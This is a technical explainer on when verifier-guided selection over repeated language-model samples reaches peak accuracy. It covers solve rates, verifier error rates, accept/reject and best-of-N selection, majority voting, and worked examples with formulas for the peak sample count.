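# Predicting the sample count at which verifier-guided selection accuracy peaks

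## The accuracy curve and the quantities that shape it

Repeated sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining it. The model answers the same problem many times, and a second program, the verifier, selects one answer to submit. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. For code, the verifier is often a set of unit tests, short programs that run the answer and check its output. For mathematics and open-ended questions, it may be a reward model (a network that scores each answer's quality) or another language model acting as a judge.

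If the verifier never makes a mistake, extra samples cannot lower accuracy. Proof checkers come close to this, but most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Accuracy can then rise to a peak and fall as the number of samples grows. The location of the peak depends on how often the model solves the problem, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and how the verifier's scores are distributed.

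Generating at least one correct answer is much easier than selecting a correct answer from the pool. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics word problems, using the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The paper also tested three selection methods, based on majority voting and a reward model, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Selection is difficult partly because wrong answers can far outnumber right ones. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 10,000 samples contain about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and each wrong one is another chance for the verifier to err.

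### One problem in numbers

The *solve rate*, p, is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. In the invented example used here, p = 0.1. The *sample count*, N, is the number of answers drawn before one is submitted. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct. The probability that all N are wrong is (1 − p)^N, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 65% at ten samples and 99.5% at fifty.

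Two more numbers describe the verifier. The *true-positive rate*, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and the *false-positive rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose t = 0.9, f = 0.1, and 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are correct, so p = 0.1. The verifier accepts 90 of the correct answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. The *acceptance rate*, s = pt + (1 − p)f, is therefore 0.18, and half of the accepted answers are wrong.

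### Two figures with the same name

Authors use the name "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. One is f, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is 0.1 in the example. The other is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, (1 − p)f / s, which is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

Statisticians usually call the second figure the false discovery rate, though the glossary in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) lists "False Positives Rate" as a synonym. Its complement, the share of accepted answers that are right, is the precision. *P-values* (2016) describes the same confusion among researchers who read a significance level as the chance that a reported finding is false. The formula in that article requires the prevalence of real effects as well as the test's error rates. In repeated sampling, the solve rate p takes the place of prevalence.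 With t and f unchanged, 10% of accepted answers are wrong when p = 0.5 and 92% are wrong when p = 0.01.

Confusing the share of accepted answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are accepted can reverse a conclusion. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied HumanEval+, a programming benchmark that adds extensive hidden tests to an older, weaker set. They used the old tests as the verifier and the full set as the truth, and found that accepted answers were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used the same benchmark but measured the share of wrong answers that were accepted, which rose with model ability from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, although the two trends run in opposite directions.

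Both can be true at once, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch even though it makes far fewer of them. If the tests accept every right answer, a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05 has 31% wrong answers among those that pass, while a strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has only 3%. From here on, "false-positive rate" refers only to f, because the formulas for the accuracy curve take f as their input.

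### From a pool of answers to one submission

A system can turn verdicts into a submission in two main ways. *Accept/reject selection* submits either a random accepted answer or the first accepted one, and fails if the verifier accepts nothing. *Top-score selection*, which most papers call best-of-N, submits the answer with the highest score. Stroebl and colleagues make the same distinction between verification, which judges each answer separately, and ranking, which compares them.

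In the example, accept/reject accuracy is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, times the share of accepted answers that are right. The first factor approaches 1 as N grows, and the second stays at 0.5. Accuracy therefore approaches a limit of 50%, called the *accuracy ceiling*.

Knowing t and f is not enough to predict the accuracy of top-score selection, because the highest score in a large pool comes from the upper tail of the score distribution. Suppose the same verifier sorts answers into three score bands and "accepts" the upper two. The counts below are per 1,000 sampled answers and agree with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

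| Score band | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 810 | 1% |
| Middle | 88 | 72 | 55% |
| High | 2 | 18 | 10% |

The last column is the *local precision*, the share of correct answers among those with a given score. It rises from the low band to the middle band, then falls in the top band, where most answers are wrong. These top-scoring answers are also rare, at 20 in 1,000. A small pool usually contains none of them, so the submission comes from the middle band, but a pool of several hundred almost always contains at least one, so the submission comes from the top band.

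The resulting accuracy at each sample count follows from the chance that each band is the highest one occupied, with ties broken at random:

| Sample count | Coverage | Accept/reject accuracy | Top-score accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| 14 | 77.1% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| 200 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 10.8% |

The accept/reject column levels off and the top-score column falls. These call for different decisions, though people often describe both as "sampling stops helping". Extra samples only waste money once a curve has leveled off, but they lower accuracy when the curve is falling. The MATH result of Brown and colleagues is a plateau, since accuracy rose by less than one point and did not drop. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Whether or Where?* that real downturns were rare across public pools of answers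 and occurred only in code generation.

A curve may also bend down because it plots something other than accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that had passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, reward peaked at five or fewer attempts for all four models they plotted. Reward can decline while accuracy is still rising slowly, because a few extra right answers may not offset the penalties for the extra wrong ones.

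### What a prediction contains

Gui and colleagues separate three easily confused questions about top-score selection: whether accuracy can start to fall as samples are added, at what sample count it does so, and how fast it falls. For practical use, a prediction needs to cover whether there is a peak, the sample count at which it occurs (the *peak count*, N*), the accuracy there, and the ceiling, which is the limit that accuracy approaches with endless sampling. For top-score selection in the example, accuracy peaks at 40.6% when N* is 14, and the ceiling is 10%. The word "ceiling" is slightly awkward because the curve passes well above this limit before approaching it.

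The height of the peak is often easier to estimate than its position. In the example, any sample count from 10 to 20 gives an accuracy within two points of the best, so an estimate of N* can be off by several samples with little loss of accuracy. Missing the peak altogether is a more serious error, because someone who measured this curve only up to ten samples would see it still rising and might reasonably choose 200.

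Average verifier quality does not predict this. In the example, a randomly drawn right answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one 89% of the time, counting ties as half. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that this pairwise comparison determines only the first step of the curve, from one sample to two. The extreme scores determine where the curve ends. Together they produce four typical shapes for a single problem: steady improvement, a dip followed by recovery, a rise followed by decline, and steady decline.

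Yano and colleagues also derive a *crossover count*, the sample count at which the best wrong answer typically scores as high as the best right one. They state that it indicates a scale, not the exact optimum. The two can be far apart, as in the three-band example. Its bands are so coarse that the best right and best wrong answers tie over a long range of sample counts. A wrong answer is more likely than not to reach the high band only from 39 samples on, but accuracy has been falling since 14. The decline starts earlier because once the pool probably holds a decent right answer, even an occasional high-scoring wrong answer outweighs the gain from further sampling.

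To predict the accuracy curve for a real system, an engineer needs a *pilot*, a small set of samples with known correctness from which to estimate p, t, f and the score distributions. Iyengar typically uses 8 to 64 samples per problem.

### One problem and a whole benchmark

Everything so far concerns one problem, but published curves almost always show an average over a benchmark. Putting an average solve rate into a single-problem formula overstates coverage when solve rates vary between problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had p = 0.27, ten samples would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems and extra samples on those problems add little. The same caution applies to t and f, which also vary between problems.

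Averaging over problems also moves the peak. Consider a benchmark made up of the three-band problem and a second invented problem that has the same solve rate but a perfect verifier, so its top-score accuracy never falls. The average of the two curves peaks at about 30 samples, with 65% accuracy, and then declines towards 55%. Thirty is the best single setting for this benchmark, but it is twice the best count for the three-band problem and too low for the other. Any prediction therefore has to be identified as being for a single problem or for a population of problems.

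### Independent answers

The models of the accuracy curve all assume that, given the problem, the sampled answers are independent of one another. Iyengar, Yano and colleagues, and Gui and colleagues all state this in some form. Under this assumption, the probability that all N answers are wrong is (1 − p)^N.

Attempts are assumed to be independent only given the problem, meaning that once p is known, earlier failures carry no further information. Across a benchmark, outcomes are strongly related, because ten failures on a problem are good evidence that it is hard and that the eleventh attempt will fail too. Ordinary repeated sampling comes close to meeting the assumption by design. Brown and colleagues, for example, drew every answer with the same prompt and settings and kept the attempts isolated. A system that shows the model its earlier attempts breaks the assumption.

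The verifier can also make the verdicts dependent, even when the answers are independent. If a system writes a new set of unit tests each time it tackles a problem and uses that set on the whole pool, a weak set can pass many wrong answers together. Iyengar's formula leaves out dependence among the answers to one problem, including duplicates and near-duplicates, and he warns that this may bias predictions, especially at large N.

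Repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent, even though fresh answers may be close to independent draws. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem MATH set, were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A formula that treats repeated verdicts as independent will therefore overestimate how much extra judging helps.

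## Checking whether the selection rule can produce a peak

Some selection rules cannot produce a peak whatever the verifier's error rates, and an engineer can rule them out before collecting any data. The main case is accept/reject selection, here in the version that submits the first accepted answer. Each draw is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and the verifier rejects it with probability 1 − s. A correct submission comes from draw i if the verifier rejects the first i − 1 draws and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1) · pt. Adding these terms from i = 1 to N gives the success probability:

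S(N) = (pt / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula for independent answers and shows that it also holds for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers. He assigns each answer a random arrival time, which makes the earliest accepted answer equally likely to be any of the accepted ones. Picking the earliest accepted answer is therefore as accurate as picking one at random.

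### Why accuracy cannot fall

One more draw raises accuracy by pt(1 − s)^N, which is never negative. The extra answer matters only when the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones, and the system would otherwise fail in that case. Accuracy averaged over problems cannot fall either, however p, t and f vary between them, because it does not fall on any single problem.

The conclusion holds under weaker assumptions than the formula requires. A system that submits the first accepted answer never replaces it, even if the answers are near-duplicates or a weak test suite passes many wrong ones together. This dependence changes the accuracy but cannot make it fall as the sample count grows, as long as the verifier applies the same standard at every sample count.

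If someone scores first-accepted selection on nested pools, where the pool of 20 answers contains the pool of 10, the measured accuracy cannot fall as the number of answers, N, grows, even by chance. If it does fall, the system is using a different rule or its acceptance threshold changes with N.

### The ceiling

The accuracy ceiling in the formula is pt/s. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.50 for a problem with p = 0.1, as in the earlier example, and 0.009 / 0.108 = 0.083 for a problem with p = 0.01. On the harder problem, coverage exceeds 99% at 500 samples, but accuracy stays at 8.3% because accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones by eleven to one.

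The ceiling also equals 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · (f/t)), so the verifier affects it only through the ratio f/t. For hard problems, nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering f. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts the 8.3% ceiling to only 9.2%, while cutting f from 0.1 to about 0.009 lifts it to 50%.

Accuracy reaches 99% of the ceiling after 24 samples on the easier problem and 41 on the harder one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system that stops at its first accepted answer makes 1/s draws on average, which is 5.6 for the easier problem and 9.3 for the harder one. Stopping early does not reduce accuracy under this rule. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping early matched the success of a fixed sample count while using 5% to 25% less compute.

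The ceiling also limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a weak model cannot match a strong one, however many attempts it gets, if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the share of the weak model's accepted answers that are correct. For this reason, several of the models they tested on HumanEval+ could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

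### How a ceiling comes to look like a peak

Noise is the simplest cause of an apparent peak. On 500 problems with accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, while going from 20 samples to an unlimited number in the p = 0.1 example gains only 0.9 points. If each sample count uses a fresh pool, the highest measured point can fall anywhere on the plateau and easily be reported as the optimum.

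People also plot the wrong quantity, the share of submissions that are right. This share can fall while accuracy rises, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this: among tasks that first pass the verifier at budget N, the expected share of false positives rises with N. Human experts and language-model judges rechecked accepted answers and found the same trend. In an invented benchmark, half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 throughout. As N goes from one to its limit, the share of submissions that are right falls from 75% to 49%, but accuracy rises from 23% to 49%. The additional wrong answers don't lower accuracy because they are on problems where the system previously submitted nothing, which also counts as a failure.

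Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower accuracy by at most N times the average false-positive rate f, compared with a verifier that makes none. With f = 0.001 and 50 samples, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. At small sample counts, the curve therefore looks as if the verifier were almost perfect, and someone who extrapolates that early climb may mistake the later flattening for a decline.

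### Submitting a rejected answer

Counting an empty set of accepted answers as a failure can lower accuracy substantially when N is small. Iyengar reports that a coding agent resolved 32.5% of the real software issues in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark in one attempt, but only 25.1% when a language-model verifier had to approve the patch first. The verifier rejected some correct patches, and the system had no second attempt to use instead.

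The alternative is to submit a random rejected answer when the verifier accepts none. Write L for the ceiling pt/s. The submission is right with probability L if the verifier accepts something, and with probability p(1 − t)/(1 − s) if it does not. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and simplifying gives:

S(N) = L + (p − L)(1 − s)^(N−1)

At N = 1 this equals p, because the system submits its only answer whatever the verdict. Similarly, the exponent is N − 1 because after N − 1 rejections the system might as well submit the last answer unchecked, and that answer is right with probability p.

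The curve moves steadily from p to L, so its direction depends on which is larger. Substituting for s gives L − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. Accuracy therefore rises with N when t > f, stays flat when t = f, and falls when t < f.

Two earlier papers contain this result in other notation. Mukherjee and colleagues derive it for a batch of N + 1 answers of which the verifier checks N. They write it in terms of t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. Their measurements on one grade-school mathematics question, using 10,000 stored answers from a Qwen model, closely match the prediction. The match mostly confirms the algebra, since they set the verifier's error rates themselves and drew answers independently from the stored pool.

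In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) give the special case p = 1/2. They assume that the verifier is right more than half the time on both correct and wrong answers, which makes t larger than f, so accuracy in their model rises with N. Their main theorem is that, at any fixed N of two or more, accuracy improves as the verifier rejects more of the wrong answers. Their lemma describes top-score selection with scores of 0 and 1, so it also shows that a pass/fail score cannot produce a peak on a single problem.

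The table compares the two rules for p = 0.1. The good verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The bad verifier is hypothetical, with t = 0.2 and f = 0.4. A unit test with a wrong expected output could behave this way, rejecting most correct programs and passing those that produce the same wrong output.

| Sample count | Good verifier, fail if none accepted | Good verifier, submit a rejected answer | Bad verifier, fail if none accepted | Bad verifier, submit a rejected answer |
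|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 17.2% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With the bad verifier, accuracy rises with sample count if the system submits only accepted answers, and falls towards the same limit if it submits a rejected answer when none is accepted. Accuracy is still higher with this fallback, because it only adds correct submissions on problems the system would otherwise fail. If wrong submissions carry no penalty, the decline justifies sampling only once on such a problem, but not dropping the fallback. Engineers rarely know in advance which problems these are, and average accuracy can peak on a benchmark that mixes them with ordinary ones.

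### Asking the verifier more than once

A system can also collect several verdicts on each answer and accept the answer if most are favorable. For a fixed number of verdicts per answer, k, the majority verdict behaves like a single verifier with true-positive rate T_k and false-positive rate F_k. Accuracy under accept/reject selection therefore still cannot fall as N grows. Increasing k, however, can lower the accuracy ceiling.

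Iyengar describes each answer by the chance that a single call accepts it. Majority voting pushes this chance towards 0 or 1. With enough calls, an answer that 75% of calls accept will almost always pass, and an answer that 5% accept will almost never pass. Putting T_k and F_k into the ceiling formula shows that k calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

so voting has to multiply the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. A higher false-positive rate is not enough by itself, as two of his constructed cases show. In both, p = 0.4 and unlimited voting raises the false-positive rate from 0.47 to 0.60. In the first case, 90% of right answers always pass and the rest never do, so voting cannot help them, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, each right answer passes 60% of calls. Voting then raises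 the true-positive rate from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling goes up from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Eight language-model judges had already given verdicts on these answers, and he treated each call as the verdict of one judge chosen at random.

| Change from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
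|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Ceiling on individual problems | Fell on 61% of them | Rose on 86% of them |
| Average ceiling | Flat at about 0.72 | From 0.569 to 0.638 |
| Accuracy, in percentage points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 at N = 4, +3.3 at N = 16, +4.8 at N = 64 |

The MATH-500 judges meet the condition for a lower ceiling, but the effect on accuracy is negligible. Spending too much of the budget on judge calls causes a larger loss. When each call cost as much as generating an answer, always making nine calls left MATH-500 accuracy 1.7 points below the best available split between judging and generating answers. On GPQA, the same policy was 3.8 points below the best split, even though extra calls help there, because it left less money for generating answers.

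Shared mistakes limit what extra judges can add. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and estimates that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. By the standard formula for equally correlated errors, even an unlimited number of judges at that correlation would provide less information than five independent ones.

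Calling the same model again may add nothing. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) includes a small test on legal documents, with twelve calls for each of 30 decisions. With a fixed prompt, Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer all twelve times for every decision, so no vote could have changed the outcome. Similarly, in Iyengar's model, if every answer's chance of acceptance is either 0 or 1, neither T_k nor F_k changes with k.

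### Voting on the answers

Without a verifier, a system can submit the most common answer among its samples. Unlike accept/reject selection, this rule can lose accuracy as N grows. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) analyzes tasks with two possible answers, where p is the probability that a sample is correct. When N is large, the majority answer is almost certainly right if p is above 1/2 and almost certainly wrong if p is below 1/2. At p = 0.45, accuracy is 42.5% with three votes and approaches zero as N grows. Accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems with p above 1/2, plus half the share with p exactly 1/2.

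Liu also shows that two calls per problem, on a validation set with known answers, are enough to bound three-vote accuracy. Three votes are certain to beat one if problems with exactly one right call are more than twice as common as problems with two wrong calls. Suppose that in an invented set of 1,000 problems, both calls are right on 750, one is right on 180 and neither is right on 70, and that these shares are exact for the whole population. Single-call accuracy is then 84%. The condition holds because 180 is more than twice 70, and Liu's bounds put three-vote accuracy between 85.1% and 91.1%.

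The same counts are consistent with a limiting accuracy anywhere from 72% to 100%. Voting can therefore improve accuracy at first and later reduce it to well below that of a single call, and two calls per problem are not enough to tell whether that later drop will occur.

### Checklist for a decline

The first row of this table is the baseline. Each of the other rows adds or changes something that can make a curve fall as N grows.

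| Selection rule | Curve for one problem | Average over problems |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an accepted answer, otherwise fail | Never falls | Never falls |
| The same, with a penalty for wrong submissions | Net reward only rises or only falls | Can peak |
| Submit a rejected answer if the verifier accepts none | Rises if t > f, falls if t < f | Can peak if t < f on some problems |
| Majority vote on a two-answer task | Rises if p > 1/2, falls if p < 1/2 | Can peak |
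| Top-score selection | Can peak | Can peak |

Top-score selection is the only rule here whose accuracy can peak on a single problem. A peak requires at least three distinct scores, and local precision (the share of right answers at a given score) must fall somewhere as the score rises, for example when wrong answers dominate the top of the range. If local precision always rises with the score, more samples cannot lower accuracy.

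Real systems often combine several rows. Kang and colleagues' system first discards answers whose calculations fail a code check, then uses a reward model to choose among the rest. The first step is accept/reject, but the second is top-score selection, so the baseline guarantee does not apply. If every answer fails the check, all the combined scores are zero and the formula still selects an answer, so the fallback also matters. The published results also use a weighted form of best-of-N, which normally means adding up the scores of answers that agree, a kind of voting. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, accuracy rose at every doubling of the sample count, from 27.0% at one sample to 50.6% at 64. A peak is still possible under this selection rule, but it would have to come after 64 samples.

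## Computing the peak for a mix of easy and hard problems

A benchmark average can peak as the sample count grows because extra samples help on some problems and hurt on others. This can happen with accept/reject selection that penalizes wrong submissions, with the fallback that submits a rejected answer, and with majority voting on two-answer tasks. The average peaks when the gains come early and the losses go on for longer, and one short formula locates the peak in every case.

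### Where gains and losses balance

Divide the benchmark into an easy group, where more samples raise the result, and a hard group, where they lower it. Suppose that going from N to N + 1 samples adds A·x^N to the benchmark average through the easy problems and removes B·y^N through the hard ones. A and B are positive and include each group's share of the benchmark. The numbers x and y lie between 0 and 1 and describe how quickly the effect of another sample fades. The net change is

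A·x^N − B·y^N

Under accept/reject selection, the effect of another sample shrinks as (1 − s)^N, so x and y are the two groups' rejection rates. On easy problems, x is small because the verifier usually accepts one of the first few samples.

The net change is positive as long as (y/x)^N is less than A/B. If y is larger than x, the left side grows with N and eventually passes A/B, at

R = ln(A/B) / ln(y/x)

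The peak count N* is R rounded up to a whole number. If R is already whole, N = R and N = R + 1 are equally good. The formula applies only if the first extra sample raises the average, since otherwise the average falls from the start. If x is larger than y, an average that falls at first recovers later.

Adding up all the changes after the peak gives the total drop from the peak to the limit:

B·y^N* / (1 − y) − A·x^N* / (1 − x)

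This second figure is often more useful, because searching for the exact sample count is hardly worthwhile when the peak is only half a point above the limit.

The group shares enter R only through a logarithm, so errors in them have a limited effect on it. If y is twice x, doubling A/B moves the peak by exactly one sample. Errors in x and y matter much more when the two are close, because ln(y/x) is then near zero and R becomes large and unstable.

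### A penalty for wrong submissions

Stroebl and colleagues supplement their measured reward curves with a theoretical model in which every task is either easy or hard and the language model cannot distinguish the two. They set the parameters to values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, counting a task as easy if Llama solves it at least half the time. 58% of the tasks are easy, and Llama's solve rate is 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones.

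The verifier has the same error rates on both groups. It accepts every correct answer, so t = 1, and it rejects a wrong answer with probability 0.75, which the paper calls soundness, so f = 0.25. A correct submission earns 1, a wrong one costs a penalty, and submitting nothing earns 0. Attempts are free. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome of one attempt | Easy task | Hard task |
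|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts a right answer | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Verifier accepts a wrong answer | 0.0325 | 0.2175 |
| Verifier rejects the answer | 0.0975 | 0.6525 |

These probabilities do not change from one attempt to the next. The mix of unfinished tasks does change, because the verifier rarely rejects an attempt at an easy task and often rejects one at a hard task. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is easy after k rejections is

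0.58 · 0.0975^k / (0.58 · 0.0975^k + 0.42 · 0.6525^k)

The probability that the task is easy starts at 58% and falls to 17% after one rejection and 3% after two, so a third attempt is almost always at a hard task. Across the first three attempts, the chance of a correct submission falls from 56% to 26% to 15%, while the chance of a wrong one rises from 11% to 19% to 21%. Stroebl and colleagues note that this rise is surprising at first, since samples are independent, and they explain it by the two-humped distribution of task difficulty in their data.

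Write λ for the penalty. An attempt at an easy task is worth 0.87 − 0.0325λ on average, and an attempt at a hard task is worth 0.13 − 0.2175λ. Hard tasks have negative value once λ exceeds 0.13 / 0.2175 = 0.598. Above that penalty the formula applies with

A = 0.58 · (0.87 − 0.0325λ), B = 0.42 · (0.2175λ − 0.13), x = 0.0975, y = 0.6525

At λ = 1, A is 0.486 and B is 0.037, which gives R = 1.36 and a peak at two attempts. At λ = 0.7, R is 2.08 and the peak is at three. At λ = 2, R is 0.68 and a single attempt is best. These counts agree with the paper's plot for the same three penalties, where reward peaks at three or fewer attempts. The table shows the average reward per task, recomputed from the paper's parameters.

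| Penalty | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.559 | 0.644 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.716 |
| 0.7 | 0.482 | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.518 |
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.472 | 0.461 | 0.452 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.301 | 0.251 | 0.215 | 0.149 |

With no penalty, reward equals accuracy and has no peak. At a penalty of 0.7, reward falls from its peak by less than one hundredth of a point per task when attempts are unlimited. At a penalty of 2, it falls by more than half.

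We can find the best number of attempts by solving for the penalty at which each attempt breaks even, and larger counts are best only over a small range of penalties. One attempt is best for penalties between 1.38 and 5.07, two between 0.72 and 1.38, and three only between 0.62 and 0.72, which just includes the paper's choice of 0.7. Above 5.07, even the first attempt loses reward on average, so the system should submit nothing. In the paper's calculations, a penalty of 10 makes zero attempts the best choice for almost all the language models.

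The paper's formula for the value of attempt k has an error that affects anyone reproducing these rewards. The formula multiplies the expected reward of an attempt on a task that is still open by the probability that the task is still open. That probability should weight the two groups by their original shares, 0.58 and 0.42, but the printed formula weights them by the updated beliefs and so counts the earlier rejections twice. For the second attempt, the correct probability is 0.58 · 0.0975 + 0.42 · 0.6525 = 0.331, but the printed formula gives 0.558. At a penalty of 1, the second attempt then appears to add 0.039 instead of 0.023. The best number of attempts stays the same, because the probability is positive either way and cannot change the sign of an attempt's value.

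Using a single solve rate for all hard tasks is a more serious limitation. Suppose that half of them have a solve rate of 0.26 and the model never solves the other half, so the average is still 0.13. With a penalty of 0.5, reward in the two-group model keeps rising with more attempts, because an attempt at an average hard task has positive value. If the solvable and impossible hard tasks are treated as separate groups, making three in total, reward peaks at three attempts. Attempts at the impossible tasks can only lower reward, and these tasks go longest without an accepted answer, so they account for most of the later attempts. If a benchmark contains tasks that the model never solves, and the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers to them, any positive penalty will eventually make reward fall.

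### Problems on which the verifier is backwards

Accuracy itself can peak, even without a penalty, if the system submits a random rejected answer when the verifier accepts none. Accuracy on a benchmark then peaks only if some problems have t < f. On those problems, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, so extra samples lower accuracy.

In an invented benchmark, 70% of the problems have p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and the other 30% have p = 0.2, t = 0.1 and f = 0.2. The acceptance rates are 0.58 for the first group and 0.18 for the second.

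For this rule, going from N to N + 1 samples changes accuracy on one problem by

p(1 − p)(t − f)(1 − s)^(N−1)

Multiplying by the group shares gives a gain of 0.1344 · 0.42^(N−1) from the well-verified problems and a loss of 0.0048 · 0.82^(N−1) from the others. The formula gives the turning point for the exponent, N − 1, as ln(28) / ln(0.82/0.42) = 4.98, so N = 5.98 and the peak is at six samples.

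| Sample count | Well-verified problems | Badly verified problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 17.1% | 66.2% |
| 6 | 92.7% | 14.4% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 12.6% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 93.1% | 11.3% | 68.6% |
| Limit | 93.1% | 11.1% | 68.5% |

Six and seven samples are almost tied, at 69.192% and 69.189%. Accuracy falls only 0.7 points after the peak, although the verifier tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones on nearly a third of the benchmark. Accuracy on those problems starts at 20%, so it can't fall far. It drops by a total of 8.9 points on each problem, which lowers the benchmark average by 2.7 points. About two thirds of that loss occurs by the sixth sample, but gains on the other problems outweigh it.

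If the share of badly verified problems falls from 30% to 10%, the peak moves only from six samples to eight, but the drop in accuracy after the peak shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.15. So an engineer who sees no decline in a measured curve cannot conclude that the verifier works on every problem.

Without the fallback, accuracy has no peak. It is only 67.1% at six samples and rises towards the same limit of 68.5%. If an engineer could tell the two groups apart, sampling once on the badly verified problems and many times on the rest would reach 71.2%, two points above the peak.

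### Majority voting

Voting can produce a much larger decline, because accuracy on a hard problem falls to zero. In *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) derived a closed form for the sample count at which voting accuracy peaks. They assume that each problem has two possible answers and that a share w of the problems are easy, with solve rate p1 above 1/2, while the rest are hard, with solve rate p2 below 1/2.

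An odd number of votes avoids ties, so take N = 2M − 1 and consider adding two votes. They can change the outcome only if the two answers are one vote apart. When the right answer trails by M − 1 votes to M, two right votes rescue it. When it leads by M to M − 1, two wrong votes overturn it. Subtracting the probability of an overturned result from the probability of a rescue gives the change in accuracy:

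C(2M − 1, M) · (p(1 − p))^M · (2p − 1)

Here C(2M − 1, M) is the number of ways to choose M votes out of 2M − 1. It is the same for both groups, so it affects the size of the net change but not its sign. The balance formula then applies with M in place of N:

R = ln[ w(2·p1 − 1) / ((1 − w)(1 − 2·p2)) ] / ln[ p2(1 − p2) / (p1(1 − p1)) ]

The exact peak is at 2M − 1 votes, where M is R rounded up. Chen and colleagues put the peak at 2R "up to rounding", which is always within one vote of the exact value.

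For an invented benchmark with 60% of problems at p1 = 0.8 and 40% at p2 = 0.4, R is ln(4.5) / ln(1.5) = 3.71. Rounding up gives M = 4, so the peak is at seven votes.

| Votes | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 66.1% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 60.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

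With 101 votes, the system is less accurate than with a single call. Using one vote count for every problem also loses more accuracy here than in the fallback example. Voting many times on the easy problems and calling the model once on the hard ones would give 76%, more than six points above the peak. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating each problem's difficulty and using that to set the number of calls, but leave this to future work.

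The shape of the average curve depends on which group is closer to an even split and on whether the first two extra votes help. If p1 + p2 > 1, the hard problems are closer to an even split, and their losses last longer.

| | First two extra votes raise the average | First two extra votes lower the average |
|---|---|---|
| p1 + p2 > 1 | Rises, then falls | Only falls |
| p1 + p2 < 1 | Only rises | Falls, then rises |

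In the example, the first two extra votes raise the average if more than a third of the problems are easy.

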